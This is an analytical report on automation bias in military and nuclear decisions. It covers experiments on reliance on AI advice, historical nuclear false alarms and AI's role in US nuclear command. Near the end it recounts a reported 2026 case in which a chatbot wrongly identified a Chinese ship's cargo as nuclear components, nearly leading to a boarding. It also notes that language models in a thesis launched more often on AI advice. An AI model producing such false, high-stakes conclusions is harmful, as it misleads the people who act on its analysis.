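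Horowitz and Kahn describe the low starting point as algorithm aversion and the peak as automation bias. But people who switch from a wrong answer to a right one have used the advice well, so the curve measures all reliance on the AI, not just over-reliance. The top end of the curve is also based on little data, because only 25 of about 9,000 people got both questions on the AI quiz fully right.

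There is some evidence that a background in AI improved people's judgment. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background were better at accepting an algorithm's corrections of wrong answers, and their accuracy rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

The description of the adviser made only a small difference. People were about 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice if the AI was described as extensively tested. They followed humans more often than AI when both were described that way, but followed AI more often when both were described as still in training. Many people may assume that even an unfinished algorithm gives better advice than a novice.

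People's skill at the task also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 percent of their answers after AI advice, while those with perfect scores changed 18 percent. This makes sense in principle, because someone who is bad at a task has more to gain from help. But Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues, which found that people often blame themselves for an AI's mistakes and then rely on it even more.

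Participants did little better than chance at identifying aircraft during practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would give 2.5. It is hard to call someone too trusting of an adviser if they cannot identify the aircraft themselves, particularly when the researchers have just vouched for the adviser. The results may therefore apply better to novices at an unfamiliar console than to trained operators.

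People were also about 3.5 points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. This is consistent with people relying more on a machine when they cannot check its advice themselves. However, the harder rounds always came last, so fatigue or growing familiarity with the adviser could have contributed.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The researchers call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

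The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice counted as automation bias, and failing to follow correct advice counted as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analyzed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
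| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are shares of all the trials analyzed, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. About half of the advice was wrong, so the rates roughly double if one counts only trials with wrong advice. The table's last row shows the rates predicted by Kahn and colleagues' statistical model of 870 such trials. The model also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI.

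On either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the cadets made only 20 such errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for the predicted rate is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals do not fit that description. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so the 236 cadets would have received AI advice in about 524 easier rounds, close to the 516 trials in the analysis. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 trials in the analysis.

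The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

This could greatly change the result. The cadets were right in 77 percent of their practice rounds. If their first answers in the test were equally good, about 200 of their 229 supposed rejections were cases of agreement. The public were right in only 52 percent of practice rounds, so on the same assumption about 410 of their 718 supposed rejections were agreement. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. But they suggest that the two groups may have differed considerably in how often they rejected correct advice, and cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups.

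Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. The advice was also no better than a coin toss, so any cadet who could do the task would have done well to ignore all of it.

### How much the cadet results can show

The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots such as ChatGPT had become widely used. Kahn and colleagues argue that the timing hardly matters, because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of AI and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But Horowitz and Kahn earlier theorized that experience with AI changes how much people rely on it, and the 2026 paper attributes some of the cadets' higher scores on the AI measures to wider use of AI.

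The statistical adjustment for AI background only partly solves this problem, because the index may not capture what people learn about chatbots' mistakes from three years of using them. A matched group of civilians tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison. The cadets were also all American and 72 percent male, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent male.

The cadets may have made errors less often because of West Point's teaching about AI, military training in general, the kind of people who become cadets, or greater skill at identifying the aircraft. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against the last explanation. The experiment cannot separate the other three, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training caused the difference.

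The cadets' opinions do suggest some caution about AI. Cadets who disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points. Among matched members of the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 points. But cadets were also more likely than the public to find AI exciting, so they were not hostile to it in general.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, in 8.5 percent of cases against 4.6 percent, while the description made almost no difference to the matched public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary tables, which give higher rates for both groups, but the cadets changed their answers less often than the public in both sets of figures.

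In the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the one described as still in training, and the cadets had no way of knowing this. Their response shows that they took an official assurance seriously, as Patriot crews had done in 2003. Officers who pay attention to test results are a safeguard only if the tests are realistic and someone reports the results honestly.

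The experiment could not measure errors of omission, the type closest to the Gettysburg crew's mistake, because participants without advice had no second chance to answer. In Skitka's results, training reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged, which suggests that omissions may be harder to prevent.

The stakes were also very low. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course for finishing a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. The experiment cannot show whether higher stakes would make officers check advice more or less carefully. An officer might check more carefully for fear of killing a friendly pilot, or accept the first plausible answer for fear of an incoming missile.

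Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's label from the start. The participants had already studied the picture when they saw the advice, and they may have wanted to stay consistent with their first answer. This order may partly explain why people followed wrong advice 65 percent of the time in Skitka's cockpit experiment but 8 or 18 percent of the time here, although the workload, the task and the participants also differed. Rates from one experiment are therefore a poor forecast of what a crew would do with another system.

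### A simulated nuclear warning

One undergraduate thesis tested advice about nuclear war. Its design drew on the experience of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of an American attack to be false. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance that North Korea would launch nuclear weapons, and decided whether to strike first.

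One group had only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though the student had written or altered the output for the experiment. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments were reliable in all four for one of the AI groups, while the other group saw one obvious mistake, in which the AI rated a low-risk situation as very dangerous.

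In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look especially alarming, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike. Among people who had seen only a reliable AI, 31.4 percent launched. The rate was 8.8 percent among those without an AI and 9.1 percent among those who had seen it fail. (When the student gave the same crisis to two language models in place of people, they too launched more often with the AI's advice.)

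This experiment is the closest of these to the nuclear problem, and it suggests that four good experiences with a machine may be enough for some people to make a catastrophic decision on its advice. But it is small. The percentages fit groups of roughly 35 to 45 people, so the gap between the reliable AI and no AI is about eight participants. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and the experiment tested everyone's reliance on the AI with a single crisis.

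No group received the same advice from a human expert. Participants might have followed a confident intelligence officer just as readily, in which case the problem would be deference to advice in general. Horowitz and Kahn did include human advisers, and found that people followed human advisers with extensive testing and training slightly more than the equivalent AI.

It is also debatable whether people were wrong to believe the AI. After watching it get four crises right, they had some reason to think it had detected a danger that was not obvious from the indicators. The stronger objection is to how they acted on that belief, since a 67 percent estimate still left a one-in-three chance of starting a nuclear war for nothing.

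Real officials could be more careful than the participants because so much would depend on their decisions. Or they could be more easily led, because they would be under greater stress, might have years of good experience with the system, and would face thousands of indicators that they could not read themselves. The thesis considers both possibilities but does not settle which is right.

Its most useful result for training is that seeing one failure brought the launch rate back to that of people without an AI. Skitka's students also made fewer errors of commission after learning about automation bias, but they improved much less. This may be because hearing about failures is less persuasive than seeing one, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

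It is also unclear whether the people who saw a failure learned when to trust the AI or just stopped listening to it. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust an algorithm more after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. To tell the difference, the experiment would have needed another crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading, such as an apparent attack that the AI correctly identified as a false alarm.

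## How did nuclear warning crews recognize false alarms?

Officers in real warning centers have also had to decide whether to believe a computer that reported a nuclear attack. Four false alarms are especially well known: two in the United States (1979 and 1980), one in the Soviet Union (1983), and one in Russia (1995). Declassified memos, some written within days of the events, describe the American alarms. The evidence about the other two is thinner and comes mostly from interviews and press reports, some of them from decades later.

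### Two kinds of sensor

Under an American rule called dual phenomenology, infrared satellites and ground radars should both confirm a missile attack. The satellites detect heat from the rocket motor, and the radars detect radio waves reflected off the missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980), two senators who investigated the 1980 alarms, called this a "fundamental and critical design feature".

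The rule helps because something that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. An infrared satellite would not have detected a launch, because there was no rocket plume. Two Patriot radars apparently gave matching indications of a missile in 2003, but the match did not offer this protection because both sensors were radars.

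### Three levels of conference

In 1980, officers at four command posts assessed warnings together by telephone. They worked at NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that center's backup in Maryland. SAC ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The calls had three levels of seriousness, and Hart and Goldwater counted how often the officers used each level.

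| Conference | Who took part | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 1979: 1,544 routine, 78 about possible threats. January to June 1980: 2,159 routine, 69 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Four in 1979 and 1980 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Never |

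Alarms were frequent partly because the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, and other heat sources can look like a rocket. The Soviet Union also test-launched about 50 to 60 missiles a year, according to a 1980 background paper released by the National Security Archive. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of these launches because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless. Over 18 months, the officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, and only four alarms reached the next level.

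One of the four came on October 3, 1979, when a West Coast radar mistook part of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the radar had reported the launch "with high confidence". He thought that, strictly speaking, the duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and the defense secretary into an emergency call, which the officers had considered. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use his last four or five minutes.

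Another threat assessment conference took place in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Those missiles were real, so a second type of sensor would only have confirmed that they existed. The missiles reported in the other two conferences did not exist.

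### November 1979: a simulated attack

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, involving 1,400 missiles according to a later National Security Archive release. Software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow fed into the live warning display. The picture was convincing because its designers had meant it to resemble a real attack. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it had the signatures of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

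In the 1979 NORAD false alarm, officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that the sensor readings could not have come from a real attack. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had found no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Jimmy Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979). He wrote that officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives NORAD's time as eight minutes.

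By then the alarm had escalated to a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account is more credible because he wrote to the president soon after the event and had access to the military's reports, although he had a reason to be reassuring.

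After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that nobody had managed to reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The duty officers had therefore rejected the warning without knowing what was wrong with it, which they could do because they had evidence that the computer could not have corrupted.

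The American satellites and newer coastal radars sent data directly to all four command posts, as well as through NORAD's computers. The officers needed this separate route in November 1979 because the sensors were working but the computers were faulty. Having two kinds of sensor would not have helped if both kinds of data had reached the officers only through those computers.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

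At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. When SAC officers called NORAD, the staff there said they had no sign of any launch.

According to Brown's account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by long-range radars. Six minutes after that, 200 missiles appeared on a screen at the Pentagon. The duty officer there convened a missile display conference, and his screen then showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

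Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognized the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. SAC could not check the long-range radars directly, because their data went only to NORAD, but it had its own satellite feed and a telephone.

The alert still lasted 33 minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, a more serious type of conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But procedure also required military precautions at that level, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

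A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their information by another route, so they never showed the false attack, and NORAD's staff had no way to see the messages they were sending.

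Three days later, there was another false alarm. Technicians had added a software check to catch a repeat, but it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. This time officers did not escalate the alarm to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

In June 1980, SAC started its bombers' engines when no sensor had detected anything. Saltini and colleagues suggest that every alert today requires confirmation by two kinds of sensor, but that was not the case then. Hart and Goldwater thought starting the engines was prudent, because bombers had only minutes to escape an attack and the crews could easily switch the engines off. An early precaution like this gave people time to check the warning, provided the Soviets did not notice it and respond with precautions of their own.

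Senators Hart and Goldwater were less satisfied with what happened after the officers realized that the data were wrong. There was an "air of confusion" while the officers looked for the source. The senators asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, and whether any set of checklists could cover every situation.

The duty officers also had better information than some of the people they might have had to wake. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, wrote that Odom once called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called back and raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

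The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this story to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. June fits better because that alarm began shortly before three in the morning, and 2,200 is the kind of number a chip that turned zeros into 2s would produce. Odom also wrote at the time that he had monitored that night's conference call and found it "eerie", according to a National Security Archive document headline.

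Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so the details may have changed in the retelling. If it is roughly right, Brzezinski came close to advising retaliation when duty officers already doubted the attack. They could see the missile count and the blank sensor readings on the same display boards, while he had only a missile count given to him by telephone. He was also about to contact the president without the missile attack conference that was supposed to bring the president in.

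### September 1983: Petrov's judgment

Early on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet center near Moscow that monitored warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red screen displayed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more missiles and changed the message to "missile strike".

Petrov called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls waiting 23 minutes before he could be sure that nothing had happened. He had reported a false alarm even though he put the odds that it was real at 50-50. A report of "low confidence" would have described his view better, although he may have feared what his superiors would do with it.

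Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists three reasons for his decision: the small number of missiles, his doubts about the satellites, and the lack of confirmation from ground radar.

Petrov said the number of missiles was his main reason for judging the alarm false. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes an interview in which he said, "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Five missiles would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate with thousands of warheads, so such a small number was good evidence against an attack, provided that Petrov understood American plans.

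Petrov's distrust of the satellites was also reasonable. They had only just entered service and were still in trial operation, according to a retired general quoted in the PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a skeptical Russian account. But this would have been a reason to doubt any alarm from them, including a correct one. Petrov was also suspicious of this alert in particular, because he doubted that it could have passed all 28 or 29 required levels of checks so cleanly.

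Petrov once said that he made his call two minutes after the alarm. Missiles from the United States would still have been beyond the range of Soviet ground radars, so a blank radar screen would not have shown whether the alarm was false. It became good evidence of a false alarm only as he waited. The lack of radar confirmation therefore helps explain how the doubt was resolved more than why he made the call, unless he called later than he remembered.

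Petrov may have had another source of information. The BBC reports that a separate group of operators told him they had seen no missiles, but that protocol required him to rely on the computer. According to the PIR Center, he said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use these operators' information, and in others that it helped him decide. It is also unclear whether the operators were watching an independent sensor or the same satellites.

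According to DePastino, a popular history writer, an investigation attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected off high clouds. If so, dual phenomenology could catch such an error, because sunlit clouds would not look like missiles on radar. Public sources do not establish how far up the chain of command the alarm went beyond the headquarters Petrov called.

### January 1995: a real rocket

On January 25, 1995, operators at a radar station in northwestern Russia detected an unidentified rocket off Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its altitude and range resembled those of an American Trident II submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The scientists had notified dozens of countries, including Russia, but the notice never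 reached the radar operators, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

The operators alerted a general on duty, who passed the warning to the highest levels. He may have feared that even a lone missile could set off a damaging electromagnetic pulse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. Russian planners thought the United States might begin an attack by exploding one warhead at high altitude to blind their radars.

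The crew resolved the doubt by continuing to track the rocket, which was heading for Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, rather than Russia. Most accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) say this took minutes, but one Russian newspaper says the whole crisis lasted around half an hour.

President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable link to his commanders, for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with them. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the system activated the briefcase automatically, but that the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day.

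Yeltsin's government had a motive to exaggerate the incident, since the war in Chechnya had made its army look weak. The officers who ran the warning system also had a motive, because a rival service was trying to take it over. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but that judgment depends on the briefcase story, the least certain part of the account.

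### Would the same checks work every time?

Crews exposed these errors in different ways, and some of their methods would have failed in the other cases.

| Alarm | Was the reported attack suspiciously small? | Could a second kind of sensor expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | No, about 1,400 missiles | Yes, within about a minute |
| June 1980 | Only in the first seconds | Yes, within minutes |
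| September 1983 | Yes, five missiles | Yes, but ground radar needed time |
| January 1995 | Yes, but Russian planners feared a single missile | No, because the rocket was real |

Petrov's main argument would not have helped in November 1979, when the simulated attack was as large as a real one. Relying on it in 1995 might have been dangerous, if Russian planners were right that a war could begin with one missile. A country that always dismissed small attacks would also show its enemies that they could begin a large attack with a small one.

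Comparing sensors worked more often, but it could only establish whether a missile existed. In 1995 the Russians also needed to know where the rocket was going and who had launched it. They learned where it was going as time passed, and they could have learned who launched it from a letter that someone in Russia already had. Similarly, the missile operator who shot down Flight 752 in 2020 lacked information that his own side's coordination center had.

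### What does Petrov's case prove?

In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) treats the Petrov case as a warning about automation bias. In Kania's view, an officer who simply trusted the computer might have caused a nuclear war, and officers who get used to relying on algorithms may be less willing to question them.

Skeptics reply that Petrov had no power to launch anything. The PIR Center says that his duty was to report the alarm to the main warning center, whose staff would have checked it against other sensors before informing the country's leaders. Podvig also told Russia Matters that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching. If the same was true in 1983, a wrong report from Petrov would not have been enough to start a war.

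Petrov was probably not the last safeguard, as skeptics argue, but their argument assumes that everyone above him would have followed procedure under great stress. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people, so Soviet officers were capable of a terrible misjudgment. Petrov's call gave his superiors a reason to doubt the computer, and nobody can know what they would have done without that call.

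His explanation also makes him a poor model for a safeguard. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues had learned to obey orders. He believed anyone else would have reported the alarm as real. Soviet protocol required him to rely on the computer, so the outcome depended partly on who was working that night. Departing from procedure is not a reliable safeguard either, since the operator who fired at Flight 752 also departed from it.

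These cases make it hard to tell whether the officers had calibrated trust. Every alarm was false, so an officer who disbelieved all of them would have had the same perfect record as one who could tell a real attack from an error. Brown worried about this in June 1980, when he told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, had complained months earlier of "complacency" about handling false alarms.

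Researchers can also study only the alarms that the world survived, and many of those went unrecorded. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that faulty equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no records of this before June 1980. Low tension between the superpowers may also have helped crews in November 1979. Wright notes that it made officers skeptical from the start. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the same errors could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

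After June 1980, SAC changed its instructions. Previously, its duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. The new rule required him, in most conditions, to first compare NORAD's information with the data coming directly from the sensors, so the check no longer depended on how skeptical the officer on duty was.

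## Where does AI advice enter nuclear decisions, and how could it mislead?

Most of the nuclear false alarms began in warning sensors or the computers connected to them, but AI could mislead leaders less directly. Militaries already use it heavily for ordinary intelligence work, and a mistaken report from that work could change what a president or warning officer believes before any sensor raises an alarm.

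### What the United States uses and plans

American statements about AI in the nuclear system seem to contradict each other, partly because people use "AI" to mean different things. The threshold-based warning software already in use is automated, but it follows rules that programmers wrote in advance. A machine learning system derives its own rules from examples. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is a machine learning system trained mainly on enormous amounts of text.

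In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal procedures for nuclear decisions. This seems to conflict with General Cotton's plan to use AI at STRATCOM, but Shanahan may have meant the warning and launch process, while Cotton may have meant the planning and analysis around it.

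If such a boundary exists, it may not be written down. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that, as far as his organization could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how AI should enter NC3. In June 2026 the analysts Michael Depp and Paul Scharre told War on the Rocks that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other concerns, though work on it had not stopped.

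| Function | What public sources describe | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing and warning assessment | Software that combines sensor data and raises alerts at preset thresholds | In use; the role of machine learning, if any, is unclear |
| Intelligence analysis and summaries | Targeting software and chatbots that combine many sources | In use outside NC3 |
| Option planning | Programs at STRATCOM and NORAD that show leaders their options and the consequences | Software in use; Cotton announced plans for AI, but how much it does is unclear |
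| Maintenance | Forecasts of which parts will fail | Proposed |
| Ordering a launch | No role for AI | Officials say that humans will decide |

Maintenance is the easiest of these uses to defend because technicians soon learn whether a forecast about a part was right, while nobody gets that kind of feedback on a recommendation about nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists maintenance and planning among the areas where AI could make nuclear operations more efficient, provided that people keep control of critical decisions. Shanahan also expects AI to be valuable in warhead design and safety, and he accepts that better early warning could make a crisis more stable.

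Specialists disagree about whether the United States should rely more on AI in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). In *PONI Live Debate*, held by the Washington think tank CSIS, Scharre argued against a motion that it should do so to improve decision-making. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) treats governance as an urgent part of modernizing NC3, alongside the technical upgrades.

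### Russia and China

Shanahan said that no state seemed to intend to put AI directly into NC3. His statement covers Russia and China too, but it is weaker evidence about those two countries because their governments disclose so little.

Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts it still required a crew in a bunker to take part, and it predates modern machine learning, so its existence does not mean that Russia uses AI in nuclear command. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not, but this doesn't establish what Russia has built.

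In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding and does not rule out AI in warning, intelligence and planning. China has been building early-warning satellites and radars and will need software to interpret their data. That software could use AI, but this is a guess based on what such systems require.

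Shanahan adds that nuclear and conventional systems overlap even more in some other nuclear-armed states than in the United States, though he does not name them. An error by a conventional AI tool might therefore affect a nuclear decision more easily in those countries. He also thinks that a state could destabilize a crisis merely by appearing to give AI a larger nuclear role. If so, precautions that a government keeps secret may do little to reassure its rivals.

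### Why conventional intelligence matters

An officer's judgment of a missile warning depends partly on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000 and then receive an alarm that is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. They should then raise their estimate to about 1 percent. But if a false intelligence report had already persuaded them that the chance was 1 in 1,000, the same alarm should raise their estimate to about 50 percent. The sensors perform identically in both cases, and the officers reason correctly from what they believe.

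The crew of the Vincennes had a similar problem in 1988, because intelligence reports had predicted an attack over the holiday weekend. A second kind of sensor cannot correct a false report about what an enemy is planning. Some nuclear decisions would also begin without a missile warning, and a president with several days to consider a threat might rely almost entirely on intelligence reports.

Shanahan describes how AI outside NC3 could affect such decisions. Image-recognition software might misidentify something, and another system might use the result and add to the error. An analyst might use a language model for a routine assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning, without anyone recording that AI had helped. An enemy might fabricate audio of a leader's statement or plant false information for AI software to find. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might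 behave in ways their operators did not expect.

AI can also change nuclear decisions by giving correct information. Software that reliably found missile submarines would threaten the forces that countries count on to survive a first strike. A government that feared losing its submarines might be more tempted to attack first. If the software only seemed reliable, the government using it might wrongly believe it could disarm its enemy.

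The amount of AI-assisted intelligence is growing quickly. The Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting platform, takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and about 5,000 afterward.

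The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but an increase like this could leave them much less time for each one. A hypothetical team of 20 people, each working eight hours a day, would have nearly ten minutes per target to review 1,000 targets a day, but only about two minutes per target to review 5,000. The time per target would fall by four-fifths for any team that did not grow.

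Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, worsen the blind spots in their thinking and speed up escalation.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the episode for CNN that September. As Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes their account, it happened as follows:

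1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
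4. The military sent aircraft into the air, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. Two of them described the preparations to board. One called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately comment to the news agency AFP. Articles in many other outlets mostly relay CNN's reporting and do not independently confirm it.

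| Reported by CNN's sources | Still unknown |
|---|---|
| The chatbot misidentified the cargo | What the ship was carrying and where it was going |
| The analyst used a chatbot with classified information | Whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system |
| The military was preparing to board | Whether boarding would have led to fighting |
| Officials found the error by rechecking the intelligence | Whether the Pentagon agrees with this account |

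*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that CNN's account did not give the destination. The uncertainty about the chatbot comes from *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. Feng quotes the technology site Ars Technica, which called the incident an AI hallucination, meaning that the model made something up. The chatbot might instead have drawn a poor inference from real documents. For example, many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, so an accurate cargo list could still lead to a false alarm. The distinction matters for prevention because checking each statement against its source would expose an invented document, but a reviewer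 might need to know about nuclear engineering to recognize a bad inference.

The analyst's second use of AI may have been as harmful as the first. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. The "F-14" label on the Vincennes's shared screen had similarly made a guess look authoritative.

The analyst's mistake fits the definition of an error of commission, and it may have involved automation bias. Those terms are harder to apply to the officers who read the report. If they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, they were relying on what looked like a colleague's work and could not have calibrated their trust in the chatbot. Shanahan had argued in 2025 that leaders should require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

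Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, emphasizes that the model misled the military under direct human supervision. This is fair evidence that a human in the loop is not enough protection. But people also stopped the operation by going back to the underlying intelligence. They had time because boarding a ship takes far longer than a missile engagement.

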